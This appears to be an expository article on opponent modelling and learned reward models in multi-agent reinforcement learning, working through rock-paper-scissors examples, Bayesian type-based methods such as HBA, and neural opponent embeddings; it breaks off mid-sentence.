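# Learned reward models and opponent modelling in multi-agent reinforcement learning

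## What an agent has to guess about the others

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After it acts, it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually comes to favour actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies several such agents in one environment, such as cars at a junction, poker players at a table or robots in a football team. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, but it can seldom inspect their internal workings to find out what that will be. Opponent modelling means learning from data to predict what another agent will do or what its goal is. A learned reward model is a function, fitted to data, that estimates how good a situation, an action or a whole course of play is. Designers use one when they do not know another agent's rewards, or when no one has managed to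 specify what their own agent should be rewarded for.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces the word "opponent" to early work on chess and similar games. Researchers still use it when the other agent is a teammate, a customer in a negotiation or the driver in the next lane.

### Markov games

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) calls this view solipsistic because it treats other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman borrowed a wider model, the Markov game, from game theory. His *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* traces the paper to a video game named sumo, to which he had wanted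 to apply reinforcement learning.

A Markov game has a set of states, a set of agents, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, each agent chooses an action. A transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, which depends on all the agents' actions. Each agent $i$ then receives a reward from its own reward function $R_i$. The game is cooperative if all the reward functions are the same, and zero-sum if there are two agents whose rewards always add up to zero. A general-sum game has no such restriction.

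A policy, or strategy, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Write $\pi_i$ for the policy of agent $i$, $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else, and $V_i$ for the total reward that agent $i$ can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. A best response is a policy that earns the most possible against given policies of the others:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

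Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that an agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so in general the agent cannot find one optimal policy and keep it.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, an agent can play an equilibrium policy without modelling its opponent and still be guaranteed at least a fixed average payoff, the value of the game, against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold outside that class. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road do equally well if both keep left or both keep right. Both outcomes are equilibria, so a driver who knows the equilibria still has to guess which side the other will take.

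Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the zero-sum guarantee. It is the value of the game minus what the policy earns against its worst-case opponent:

$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - \min_{\pi_{-i}} V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability. Some papers report one figure for a pair of policies, either the sum or the average of the two shortfalls. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that the measure is blunt. A strong chess program with one losing line that a rival could find is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Exploitability is also impossible to compute in large games, because finding the worst-case opponent would mean searching the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues therefore train a second agent to beat the first and use its winnings as an estimate.

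### Rock, paper, scissors

The running example is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which two players choose at the same moment each round. Paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats paper. A player receives a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

If the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points a round. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response. But an opponent who switches to scissors takes a point from the paper player every round, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the maximum possible. Uniform play, which picks each move at random a third of the time, averages 0 against any opponent, has an exploitability of 0 and is the only equilibrium.

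So by playing paper, the agent can gain a quarter of a point if its estimate is still right, but it loses a whole point if the opponent has already switched to scissors. If $p$ is the chance of that switch, paper earns $0.25(1-p) - p$ on average, which is positive as long as $p$ is below one in five. Much of what follows is about how an agent might learn that $p$ is small.

In repeated rock-paper-scissors, predicting the opponent's moves can evidently score much better than playing safely at random. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, collected 43 programs from competitions held in the early 2000s and ran them against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. A player that always chose paper lost an average of 613.5 points a match, and 999.2 against the opponent that exploited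 it most. Choosing moves uniformly at random averaged zero. The best program, Greenberg, runs many predictors of the other player's next move and acts on those that have done best. It gained an average of 288 points a match and lost fewer than 4 to the opponent in the pool that did best against it.

The "under 4" figure is only a lower limit on how much the policy can lose, because it covers only the opponents in the pool. When Lanctot and colleagues trained fresh learners against each program separately, the learners won at most 420 points on average across the 43 programs, compared with 316 for the strongest exploiter already in the pool.

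### Why the environment seems to change

An agent that does not model the others still feels their effect, as an average. What it experiences as the environment is

$$\bar{T}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

that is, the true transition rule averaged over whatever the others tend to do, and its rewards average out in the same way. If the others keep to fixed policies of this kind, the average holds still too. The agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and ordinary methods will solve it. If the others learn, $\pi_{-i}$ drifts and $\bar{T}$ drifts along with it, although nobody has touched $T$. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that it afflicts teams as much as rivals: a teammate's new habit alters the dynamics in the same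 way as an enemy's.

This undermines standard methods such as Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state. Q-learning is proven to find the best policy if it tries every action in every state often enough, but the proof assumes a stationary environment. In the running example, an agent that has played paper for 1,000 rounds and averages the results will estimate paper's worth at about 0.25. If the opponent then changes to scissors, the average will take 250 straight losses to fall to zero.

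The agent could instead average only the last 20 rounds. It would then react quickly when the opponent changes, but it would also sometimes react when the opponent hasn't changed, because paper still loses more often than it wins in about 7% of 20-round stretches. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the field's algorithms by how they handle changing opponents, from those that ignore the other agents, through those that forget old data, to those that model the others' reasoning.

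If both players learn, they may never stop adapting to each other. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who notices that the agent keeps playing paper switches to scissors. The agent then switches to rock, and the opponent switches to paper.

### Three unknowns

An agent may not know how the other agents act, what they want, or what it should be rewarded for itself. People often confuse these three, partly because the last two both involve a reward function.

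An opponent model describes how the other agents act. Albrecht and Stone define an agent model as a function that takes some part of the history of play and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its current goal, or a label like "aggressive". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that agents use such models because computing a best response requires some estimate of the others' policies. The classic example is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player counts the other's past moves and treats the frequencies as the other's policy. After seeing 52 rocks, 23 papers and 25 scissors, a player estimates the chance of another rock at 52% and values paper at 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27.

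Counting moves doesn't explain why the opponent favours rock. It may be clumsy, or it may have a side bet that pays a little extra each time rock comes up. If somebody cancels the bet, an agent that had worked out the opponent's rewards could predict the change in play, whereas an agent that had only counted moves could not. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Albrecht and Stone describe an early version for games such as checkers, in which David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch assumed that the opponent scores positions by a weighted sum of features, then searched for the weights and depth of lookahead that best explained its moves. Such methods need an assumption about how the other agent's goals determine its actions, usually that it maximises something. That assumption fits poorly with an opponent who plays rock only half the time,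 since a strict maximiser mixes only between moves that it values exactly equally.

Rock-paper-scissors comes with a scoring rule, but merging into traffic does not, so engineers have to decide what to reward the agent for. A car should arrive soon without frightening anyone, but few engineers could say how many seconds of delay are justified to avoid frightening one cyclist. They can instead show people recordings of two manoeuvres, ask which was better, and fit a reward model to the answers.

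The damage from a bad opponent model shows in the agent's score. A wrong guess about another agent's rewards can still predict that agent's behaviour well until circumstances change. An error in the agent's own reward model may never show in its score, because that model computes the score.

### Misspecified or exploited

A learned component is misspecified when its built-in assumptions do not match the agent or reward it describes. It is exploited when another agent gains by making it wrong or by using it. Both can happen to the same learner, and rock-paper-scissors shows the difference.

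In rock-paper-scissors, an agent might always play the move that would have earned the most against the opponent's past moves, breaking ties in favour of rock, then paper. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies this rule under the name empirical risk minimisation. The rule makes good sense if the opponent draws each move at random with fixed probabilities.

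Rotatebot, one of the 43 programs in the pool, repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order regardless of its opponent. Against it, the agent ties with rock, ties with paper, then plays paper again and loses to scissors. The counts are then level and the cycle repeats. The agent loses one round in three to a program that anyone who saw the pattern would beat every time. More data will not help because the agent's model is misspecified. It tracks the frequencies of moves, which settle at a third each, but does not record their order. Rotatebot profits by luck, since it would have played the same moves against anybody.

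Now suppose the opponent knows the agent's rule and instead plays paper, rock, scissors in a repeating cycle. The agent opens with rock and loses to paper, answers with scissors and loses to rock, then tries paper and loses to scissors. It loses every round, yet after each cycle its record of the opponent shows a third of each move, as if it had faced a harmless random player.

Ahmadi and colleagues measure this sort of gain by a "deception bonus", which is the most a player can earn by steering the learner minus the most it could earn by announcing a fixed mix of moves and sticking to it. Here the second figure is 0 and the bonus is one point a round. Some games offer no bonus, for instance those where the learner can't be steered because one of its actions is best whatever the other players do.

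Another player can exploit a component even if it starts out correct. The agent that answers the rock-heavy opponent with paper may have a perfectly accurate model, and that accuracy makes its play easy to predict. A player can also interfere with the learning process itself. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) considers a player who learns how another randomises its exploration and chooses actions that distort the other's estimates of how to improve.

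The two faults need different repairs. Letting the model take account of the previous move permanently fixes the loss to Rotatebot. Against an opponent who studies the learner, it only provides a new rule to study, and any deterministic rule in this game can lose every round to a player who knows it. Reward models can have both faults too. For example, a formula for good driving may leave out noise because its designers never thought of it, and agents trained on it may then learn that speeding loudly past everyone scores well.

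### The main positions

Researchers differ over which of these unknowns to estimate and how far to trust the estimate. Some list complete candidate strategies for the other agent, called types, and give more weight to those that predicted its moves. Others doubt that anyone can write a good enough list, so they train a neural network to represent the other agent from the history of play. Another group models the other agents as learners, because they think an agent should predict how the others' policies will change and perhaps influence that change. Advocates of safe play start from an equilibrium strategy, for its guarantee, and depart from it only as far as they can tolerate the losses if their model is wrong. Those who infer rewards from behaviour expect an agent's goals to change less often than its tactics, so that knowing its goals will still help when its tactics change. Those who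 learn rewards by asking people hold that in many tasks the objective exists only in human judgement, so the agent has to learn it from them.

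## Keeping a list of possible strategies and updating beliefs over it

An agent that only counts another player's moves starts with no idea how that player will act, and it needs many rounds before its counts are reliable. It can learn faster if it starts with a short list of complete guesses about how the other player behaves and only has to work out which one fits. Each guess, called a type, is a rule that gives the probability of each of the player's possible moves after any history of play. In rock-paper-scissors, "plays rock half the time" and "copies the opponent's last move" are both types. A type can also describe a player who learns, since the rule may depend on the whole history.

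One advantage of using types is speed, because two or three moves may be enough to tell a few candidates apart. The agent also keeps a probability for each type, which lets it measure its uncertainty. Types also predict what the other player would do in positions the players have never reached, so the agent can plan several moves ahead. A table of frequencies has no data for those positions.

### How HBA works

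*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2013) presents Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), a method for agents that must interact with unfamiliar agents, with no agreed protocol and little time to learn. It is named after John Harsanyi, who introduced types into game theory in 1967, and Richard Bellman, whose equation for planning over time the method uses.

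The designer first supplies a set of types $\Theta_j$ for the other player $j$ and gives each type a prior probability $P(\theta_j)$. After every round, HBA updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(\theta_j \mid H^t) = \frac{P(\theta_j)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\pi_j(a_j^\tau \mid H^\tau, \theta_j)}{\sum_{\hat\theta_j \in \Theta_j} P(\hat\theta_j)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\pi_j(a_j^\tau \mid H^\tau, \hat\theta_j)}$$

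Here $H^t$ is the history up to round $t$, and the product is the probability that a player of type $\theta_j$ would have made the moves that $j$ made. The result is the posterior, the agent's belief after seeing the evidence.

HBA then picks the action with the highest expected long-run payoff. Take an imagined history $\hat H$ that continues the real one and ends in state $s$. The value of action $a_i$ there is

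$$E(a_i \mid \hat H) = \sum_{\theta_j} \Pr(\theta_j \mid H^t) \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(a_j \mid \hat H, \theta_j)\, Q(a_i, a_j \mid \hat H)$$

$$Q(a_i, a_j \mid \hat H) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\left[R_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \gamma \max_{a_i'} E(a_i' \mid \hat H, a_i, a_j, s')\right]$$

The first line averages over the types and their possible moves. The second adds the immediate reward to the value of the best next action, with $\gamma$ making later rewards count for less. Because the types respond to the imagined history $\hat H$, HBA's plans can account for how its own actions will change the other player's. But the posterior stays fixed at its value for the real history $H^t$, so the value HBA calculates for an action doesn't include the benefit of what the action might reveal about the other player.

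Suppose the list for rock-paper-scissors has two types. A rock-heavy player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a paper-heavy player with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The agent initially considers them equally likely, then sees its opponent play rock, rock, scissors. A rock-heavy player would produce that sequence with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and a paper-heavy player with probability 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0156, a quarter as much. The posterior is therefore 0.8 for rock-heavy and 0.2 for paper-heavy. Seeing scissors didn't affect the posterior, because both types play it equally often.

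The agent now expects rock with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, paper with 0.30 and scissors with 0.25. Paper earns 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 on average, rock −0.05 and scissors −0.15, so paper is the best response. After the same three moves, fictitious play would give the opponent zero chance of playing paper, so the agent would expect to earn a third of a point from either rock or paper.

Planning ahead adds nothing here, since neither type reacts to what the agent does, but it matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that looks one round ahead will always defect. If its list includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, an agent that looks further ahead can predict that taking 5 points now will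 lower its score in later rounds.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested this on visitors to a Royal Society exhibition in 2012. In more than 28% of the prisoner's dilemma matches, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. This never happened with a rival program that learned from action frequencies. HBA's average payoff was no better than the rival's, so the gain went mostly to the people it played.

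### Opponents who switch

The posterior multiplies together the probabilities of all observed moves, so old moves count as much as recent ones. In the rock-paper-scissors example, every rock doubles the odds in favour of the rock-heavy type and every paper halves them. After 100 rounds against a rock-heavy player, rocks outnumber papers by 25 on average, which puts the odds at about 33 million to one. If the player then turns paper-heavy, it takes roughly another 100 rounds to bring the odds back to even. If a type gives zero probability to any observed move, its posterior probability becomes zero and stays there.

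To fix this, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy replace the product with a sum of the same probabilities, in which recent rounds can count for more. With equal weights, the sequence rock, rock, scissors gives the rock-heavy type a sum of 1.25 and the paper-heavy type 0.75, so the posterior is 0.625 to 0.375. But the agent may never become sure. Against a rock-heavy opponent, the equally weighted posterior settles near 0.55 to 0.45, however long they play. That is enough to choose paper, but it would not be enough in a game where the right action depends on near-certainty.

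The sum worked well in a simulated foraging task where two players collected food on a grid and one of them changed type every 10 to 20 steps. HBA did as well as a version that always knew the current type. In a larger task, it beat three learning algorithms even though none of its types was exactly right.

At the exhibition, 241 visitors played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against HBA and 20 against a program that counted their moves. HBA had a winning rate of 53.71%, compared with 43.98% for the counting program, but their average payoffs did not differ significantly. HBA's posteriors suggest that people changed type about every two and a half rounds. Some of these changes may be an artefact of the list of types, since a player who fitted none of them well would also appear to keep switching.

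### How much the starting beliefs matter

The prior can matter even though a few moves can outweigh it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy rely on a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which implies that an agent's predictions will eventually be correct if it gave the true type some probability at the start. But the theorem only covers predictions about the play that actually takes place, and an agent may never take the action that would tell two types apart.

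Suppose the list for a prisoner's dilemma contains only tit-for-tat and a player who always cooperates. The two behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so its beliefs don't change. Suppose also that the other player is the one who always cooperates. If HBA starts by giving that possibility a probability of one in four, it will keep cooperating and earn 3 points a round. If it starts at three in four, it will defect, discover that the other player doesn't retaliate, and earn 5 points a round from then on. A single defection would reveal which player it faces, and would lose one point against tit-for-tat, but HBA has no reason to try it because its planning ignores what it would learn.

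Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, measured how much priors matter across 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. They compared ten ways of setting the prior, from uniform to priors that favour the types HBA would earn most against. Each list held ten types, including the true one. Games lasted 100 rounds when the opponent was one of the generated types, and 10,000 when it was one of two versions of fictitious play.

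HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20. The prior still changed long-run payoffs, and the differences were often statistically significant. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors can lead to different opening moves, to which the other player then adapts. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because HBA could plan a recovery from a poor start. In other cases it enlarged the effect, because the types differed only in what they would do several rounds later, so an agent with a shorter planning horizon would have opened the same way under any prior.

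The prior that favoured types profitable for HBA raised HBA's payoffs fairly consistently, while one that favoured types that would earn high payoffs themselves raised the other player's payoffs and the two players' total. Concentrating belief on a random half of the list had no consistent effect. So a designer probably shouldn't treat a uniform prior as a neutral default, at least in small games like these where the list is known to contain the other player's true type.

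### Types with beliefs of their own

A type in HBA can be any rule, and the designer doesn't have to explain its origin. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi proposed a more ambitious version, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP). In an ordinary POMDP, an agent sees only imperfect signals of the state and keeps a probability distribution over what the state might be. In an I-POMDP, it keeps a joint distribution over the state and the other agent's type, which includes that agent's beliefs, rewards and what it can observe. Those beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent.

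This nesting has to stop somewhere. To predict what $j$ will do, agent $i$ must solve $j$'s planning problem, which requires a prediction of $i$, which requires another prediction of $j$. With no bottom level, the calculation never produces a first action from which to work upwards. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore number the levels:

$$IS_{i,\ell} = S \times \Theta_{j,\ell-1}$$

An agent at level $\ell$ has beliefs over the interactive states $IS_{i,\ell}$, each of which pairs a state of the world with a possible type of the other agent at level $\ell-1$. A level-0 agent treats the other agent as part of the environment, so it faces an ordinary single-agent problem. A level-1 agent uses the solution to that problem to predict what the other agent will do, and each higher level uses the solutions from the level below in the same way. Each added level multiplies the number of problems to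 solve. With five candidate types at every level, three levels of nesting require solving about 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 level-0 problems.

Reasoning at a deeper level doesn't always help, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If a level-0 player favours rock, level 1 answers with paper, level 2 with scissors and level 3 with rock again. A level-2 player who assumes that its opponent is at level 1 will play scissors against the level-0 player and lose a quarter of a point a round on average. An I-POMDP agent can hedge by spreading its belief over several levels, but a player who reasons more deeply than the agent's highest level is outside its list and may be able to deceive it.

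Albrecht and Ramamoorthy called I-POMDPs "extremely complex" and judged the solution methods of the time infeasible for most problems. HBA can instead include a recursive reasoner as one of its predefined types, which takes less computation, but someone has to write that type.

### Learning the list from data

HBA also requires a lot of computation, since its planning time grows exponentially with the number of rounds it looks ahead. Monte-Carlo tree search reduces this by simulating a sample of possible futures and concentrating on the promising ones. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) uses the types to guide this search. It calculates in advance how well each type does against each of the others, then uses those payoffs to build a policy that steers the simulations away from poor actions.

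Someone still has to write the list, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy admitted that specifying types by hand is cumbersome in complex domains. Yu, Su and Lu (2025), in *Planning with Quantized Opponent Models*, learn the list from recordings of play, assuming that most opponents share a few styles. They use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. One part turns each recorded course of play into a string of numbers, a quantisation step assigns that string to one of $K$ discrete codes, which serve as the types, and another part uses the code to predict the opponent's actions.

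During a game, the agent compares each type's predictions with the opponent's moves and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Yu and colleagues smooth these updates to avoid overconfidence, which is a risk when the types are estimates and small errors multiply from round to round. The agent prepares a good response to each type, mixes the responses according to its belief, and uses the mixture to guide a tree search. Unlike HBA, it also updates the belief inside its simulated futures, so it can plan around what it would learn.

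Yu and colleagues report better performance with less search than the methods they compared against. Learning the list leaves the designer with much less work, but the list only has codes for styles that appear in the recordings. The agent will have to treat an opponent with a new style as if it had the most similar style in the list.

### Sorting saboteurs by the damage they do

For a team that may contain a saboteur, there may be no recordings to learn from. One of the agents might break down or fall under an attacker's control, and its teammates know neither which one nor what it now wants. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* gave team members beliefs about which of the others had turned, but it prepared them only for worst-case attacks. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown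 Adversaries*, also prepare the team for milder ones. There are infinitely many goals that a saboteur could have, so they sort saboteurs by severity:

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the reward a fixed reference team earns when every agent cooperates, $V_{\min}$ is its reward with the most harmful saboteur in a given position, and $V$ is its reward with the saboteur being measured. If these are 100, 20 and 60, the severity is (100 − 60)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. Kazari and Dán divide the severity scale into four equal bands and treat each combination of a compromised agent and a band as one type. Their method, BATPAL, trains a saboteur for each band to do as much harm as it can to the current team while keeping its harm to the reference team within the band. Meanwhile, the team trains against all of these saboteurs, and a recurrent neural network uses past observations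 to estimate which agent is compromised and how severe the attack is.

Kazari and Dán tested the team in several environments, including a StarCraft II battle with five agents, against saboteurs it had not met in training. Against a saboteur trained to minimise the team's reward, BATPAL won 72% of battles. The three other robust methods won 35%, 22% and 20%, and a team without robust training won none. A team trained against that saboteur won 75%. Against the mildest of its own training saboteurs, though, BATPAL won 66%, while one of the rival methods won 84%.

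The choice of types accounts for much of the gain. When Kazari and Dán replaced the severity bands with four ready-made saboteurs, the win rate against the same reward-minimising attack fell from 72% to 42%. Removing the belief network lowered it to 33%. Even a version that received the true type instead of an estimate won only 34%. Kazari and Dán attribute this to the type, which records how severe an attack is but not how the attacker behaves. An uncertain estimate may therefore help by stopping the team from committing to the one saboteur it associates with that band. The pattern was weaker in a simpler navigation game, where knowing the true type hurt the team against two unfamiliar attacks and helped it against a third.

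## Letting a network learn how to represent other agents

BATPAL's results depended heavily on its designers' choice to sort saboteurs by severity. Anyone who writes a list of types has to decide in advance which differences between agents matter. This is fairly easy for rock-paper-scissors but harder for football, where two defenders may differ in how early they tackle, how closely they follow a runner, and many other unnamed habits. An attacker only needs to distinguish the habits that change what it should do, and a neural network can learn those from data without anyone naming them. The network describes the other agent with a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the agent's policy takes as an extra input.

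The designs differ mainly in what they train the network to predict, because that determines which differences between agents it picks up.

### Learning from the agent's own results

The simplest option is to predict nothing about the opponent except how much each action will earn against it. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this by extending the deep Q-network, which estimates the value of actions with a neural network instead of a table. One part of their system processes the state $s$. Another turns statistics about the opponent's past behaviour into a hidden representation $h^o$. In the version known as a mixture of experts, several small networks, the experts, each estimate the value of every action, and a gating network decides how much weight each expert gets:

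$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, Q_i(s,a), \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(W h^o + b)\big)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned, $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the softmax ensures that the weights are positive and add up to one.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors one expert has learned the values of rock, paper and scissors against a rock-heavy player (0, 0.25 and −0.25) and another against a paper-heavy player (−0.25, 0 and 0.25). If the gate gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined values are −0.05, 0.20 and −0.15. HBA reached the same numbers from a posterior of 0.8 to 0.2. With the network, nobody has to supply the two types, because training adjusts the experts and the gate together until their combined estimates fit the rewards.

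He et al. tested this in a simple grid football game against a scripted opponent that chose at random before each game whether to attack or only defend. The mixture averaged 0.675 points a game, compared with 0.616 for an ordinary deep Q-network that treated the opponent as part of the environment. Most of the gain came against the attacking opponent, where the mixture scored 0.870 and the ordinary network 0.811. Against that opponent, a network trained only against attackers scored 0.897, and one trained only against defenders scored −0.272.

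Another experiment used records of 3,610 people playing quiz bowl, in which players hear a question word by word and can buzz in at any point. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. The mixture-of-experts network averaged 1.29 points and the ordinary network 0.95. The ordinary network had adapted to the fast players who made up most of the data, so it buzzed too early against cautious ones. Against people who usually waited for the last quarter of the question, it lost 1.01 points on average, while the mixture gained 0.56.

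When He and colleagues also trained the mixture to predict which of four groups each person belonged to, its score stayed at 1.29. The same labels improved the score of a simpler design, which had one value network and joined the opponent's representation to the state, from 1.04 to 1.25. Labelling the types seems to help mainly when the design doesn't already distinguish them. The designers still chose the network's inputs, such as how often the opponent had made each kind of move.

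Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, went further and dropped the representation altogether, arguing that an accurate opponent model needs more data than most encounters provide. Their method, Learning to Exploit, looks for a base policy that a few steps of ordinary learning will turn into a good response to whoever it meets. If the policy has parameters $\theta$, and $L_i(\theta)$ is the negative of its expected reward against training opponent $i$, the method solves

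$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i), \qquad \theta_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the learning step. The base policy may therefore do badly at first, as long as it does well after adapting. The method also generates its own training opponents. It trains some to be hard to exploit even after the base policy has adapted to them, and others to play differently from those it already has.

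In rock-paper-scissors, the base policy settled near uniform play but not exactly on it. After three learning steps against an opponent who always played rock, it always played paper. A policy that started from exactly uniform play adapted much more slowly.

Wu and colleagues again allowed three steps in Leduc poker, a small version of poker. Against an opponent who always called, Learning to Exploit earned 1.34 on average, while a rival method that fit an explicit opponent model to the same short encounter lost 0.01. Against an approximate equilibrium strategy, Learning to Exploit lost 0.03 and the rival method lost 0.36. But against an opponent who played at random, Learning to Exploit earned only 0.42, while a standard method for learning to adapt earned 1.27. Three steps provide very little data for fitting an explicit model, so these results don't show how the approaches would compare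 in a long match.

### Predicting goals, actions and observations

An agent can get more out of a few observations if it assumes that the other agent resembles it. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed Self-Other Modelling, in which the agent's policy network takes both a state and a goal as input. To choose its own action, the agent puts in its own goal. To interpret another agent, it puts in that agent's situation and searches for the goal $z$ that makes the observed actions most likely:

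$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \sum_t \log \pi_{\text{self}}(a_t^{\text{other}} \mid s_t^{\text{other}}, z)$$

The agent estimates another agent's goal by working out which goal it would have been pursuing if it had acted the same way. In three tasks, some cooperative and some adversarial, agents that estimated the other agent's goal this way learned better policies.

The inference goes wrong when the other agent pursues its goals by different means. Suppose an agent that can climb stairs sees a wheeled robot turn left to avoid them. The agent would turn left only to reach something there, so it will conclude that the robot wants something on the left. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) objects that Self-Other Modelling and its successors also assume a fixed set of possible goals, which many environments don't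 provide.

In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht introduced an encoder-decoder model called LIAM. The encoder, a recurrent network, takes the learning agent's own observations and past actions and produces an embedding $z_t$. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions from $z_t$. The learning agent's policy, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, z_t)$, depends on both its current observation $o_t$ and the embedding.

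Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues train encoders of this kind with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h(f(o_t, a_{t-1})) - y_t \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $h$ is the decoder and $a_{t-1}$ is the agent's own previous action. Earlier observations and actions reach the encoder through its memory. The target $y_t$ is whatever the designer wants the embedding to capture, such as the other agent's next action or its current observation. Training adjusts $f$ and $h$ to make the average squared error as small as possible.

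During training, the designer can record $y_t$ for every agent, including things the learner could never see, such as an opponent's cards. During play, when these records are unavailable, the agent no longer needs the decoder and runs the encoder on only its own observations and actions. Many earlier methods assumed that the agent could watch everything the opponent did during the match.

Training on this loss can separate types that nobody has labelled. Suppose half the opponents are rock-heavy and half are paper-heavy, as before, and $y_t$ is (1, 0, 0) when the opponent plays rock, (0, 1, 0) for paper and (0, 0, 1) for scissors. If the embedding is the same for both kinds of player, the decoder does best by predicting the overall frequencies of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, for an average loss of about 0.656. If the embedding differs between the two kinds, the decoder can predict each player's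 own frequencies, and the loss falls to 0.625. But the loss also falls when the embedding captures differences that don't affect the agent's choices, such as which way a distant defender tends to wander.

### Imagining how the opponent will improve

An embedding fitted to past play lags behind an opponent that is still learning. In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tried to predict an opponent's improvements before they happened. Their agent first learns two models from recorded games. One uses both players' actions to predict the next state and the rewards. The other, the level-0 opponent model, predicts the opponent's actions.

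The agent then simulates games in which it plays its response to the level-0 opponent. At each point, it tries out random sequences of opponent actions over the next few steps and notes which first action leads to the highest reward for the opponent. It trains the level-0 model further on those actions to produce a level-1 model of an opponent who has adapted to the agent. Repeating the procedure gives higher levels. In rock-paper-scissors, the levels would cycle from an opponent who favours rock to one who favours scissors and then one who favours paper.

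The agent can't know which level the real opponent has reached, so it mixes the levels using weights from Bayes' rule, much as HBA does with its types. Yu, Jiang and colleagues smooth these weights and give recent moves more influence, which helps the agent keep up with an opponent who improves quickly.

The method requires the opponent's rewards, which the agent can work out from its own in a zero-sum game. For general-sum games, Yu, Jiang and colleagues assumed that they could record the opponent's rewards while collecting the training data. Looking further ahead also requires exponentially more computation for the simulations and compounds the errors of the environment model. The method adapted better than earlier ones to several kinds of opponent, especially those that were learning or reasoning about the agent.

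### Predicting the agent's own future reward

These methods fix in advance what the embedding should predict, but Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that no single target suits every game. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent needs to predict the opponent's next move and gains little from predicting future states, because each round starts over. A chess player, by contrast, needs to anticipate positions several moves ahead.

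They add a new target, the total reward $R_t$ that the agent itself will receive over the next few steps. An embedding trained on this target can leave out anything about the opponent that doesn't affect the agent. The loss is

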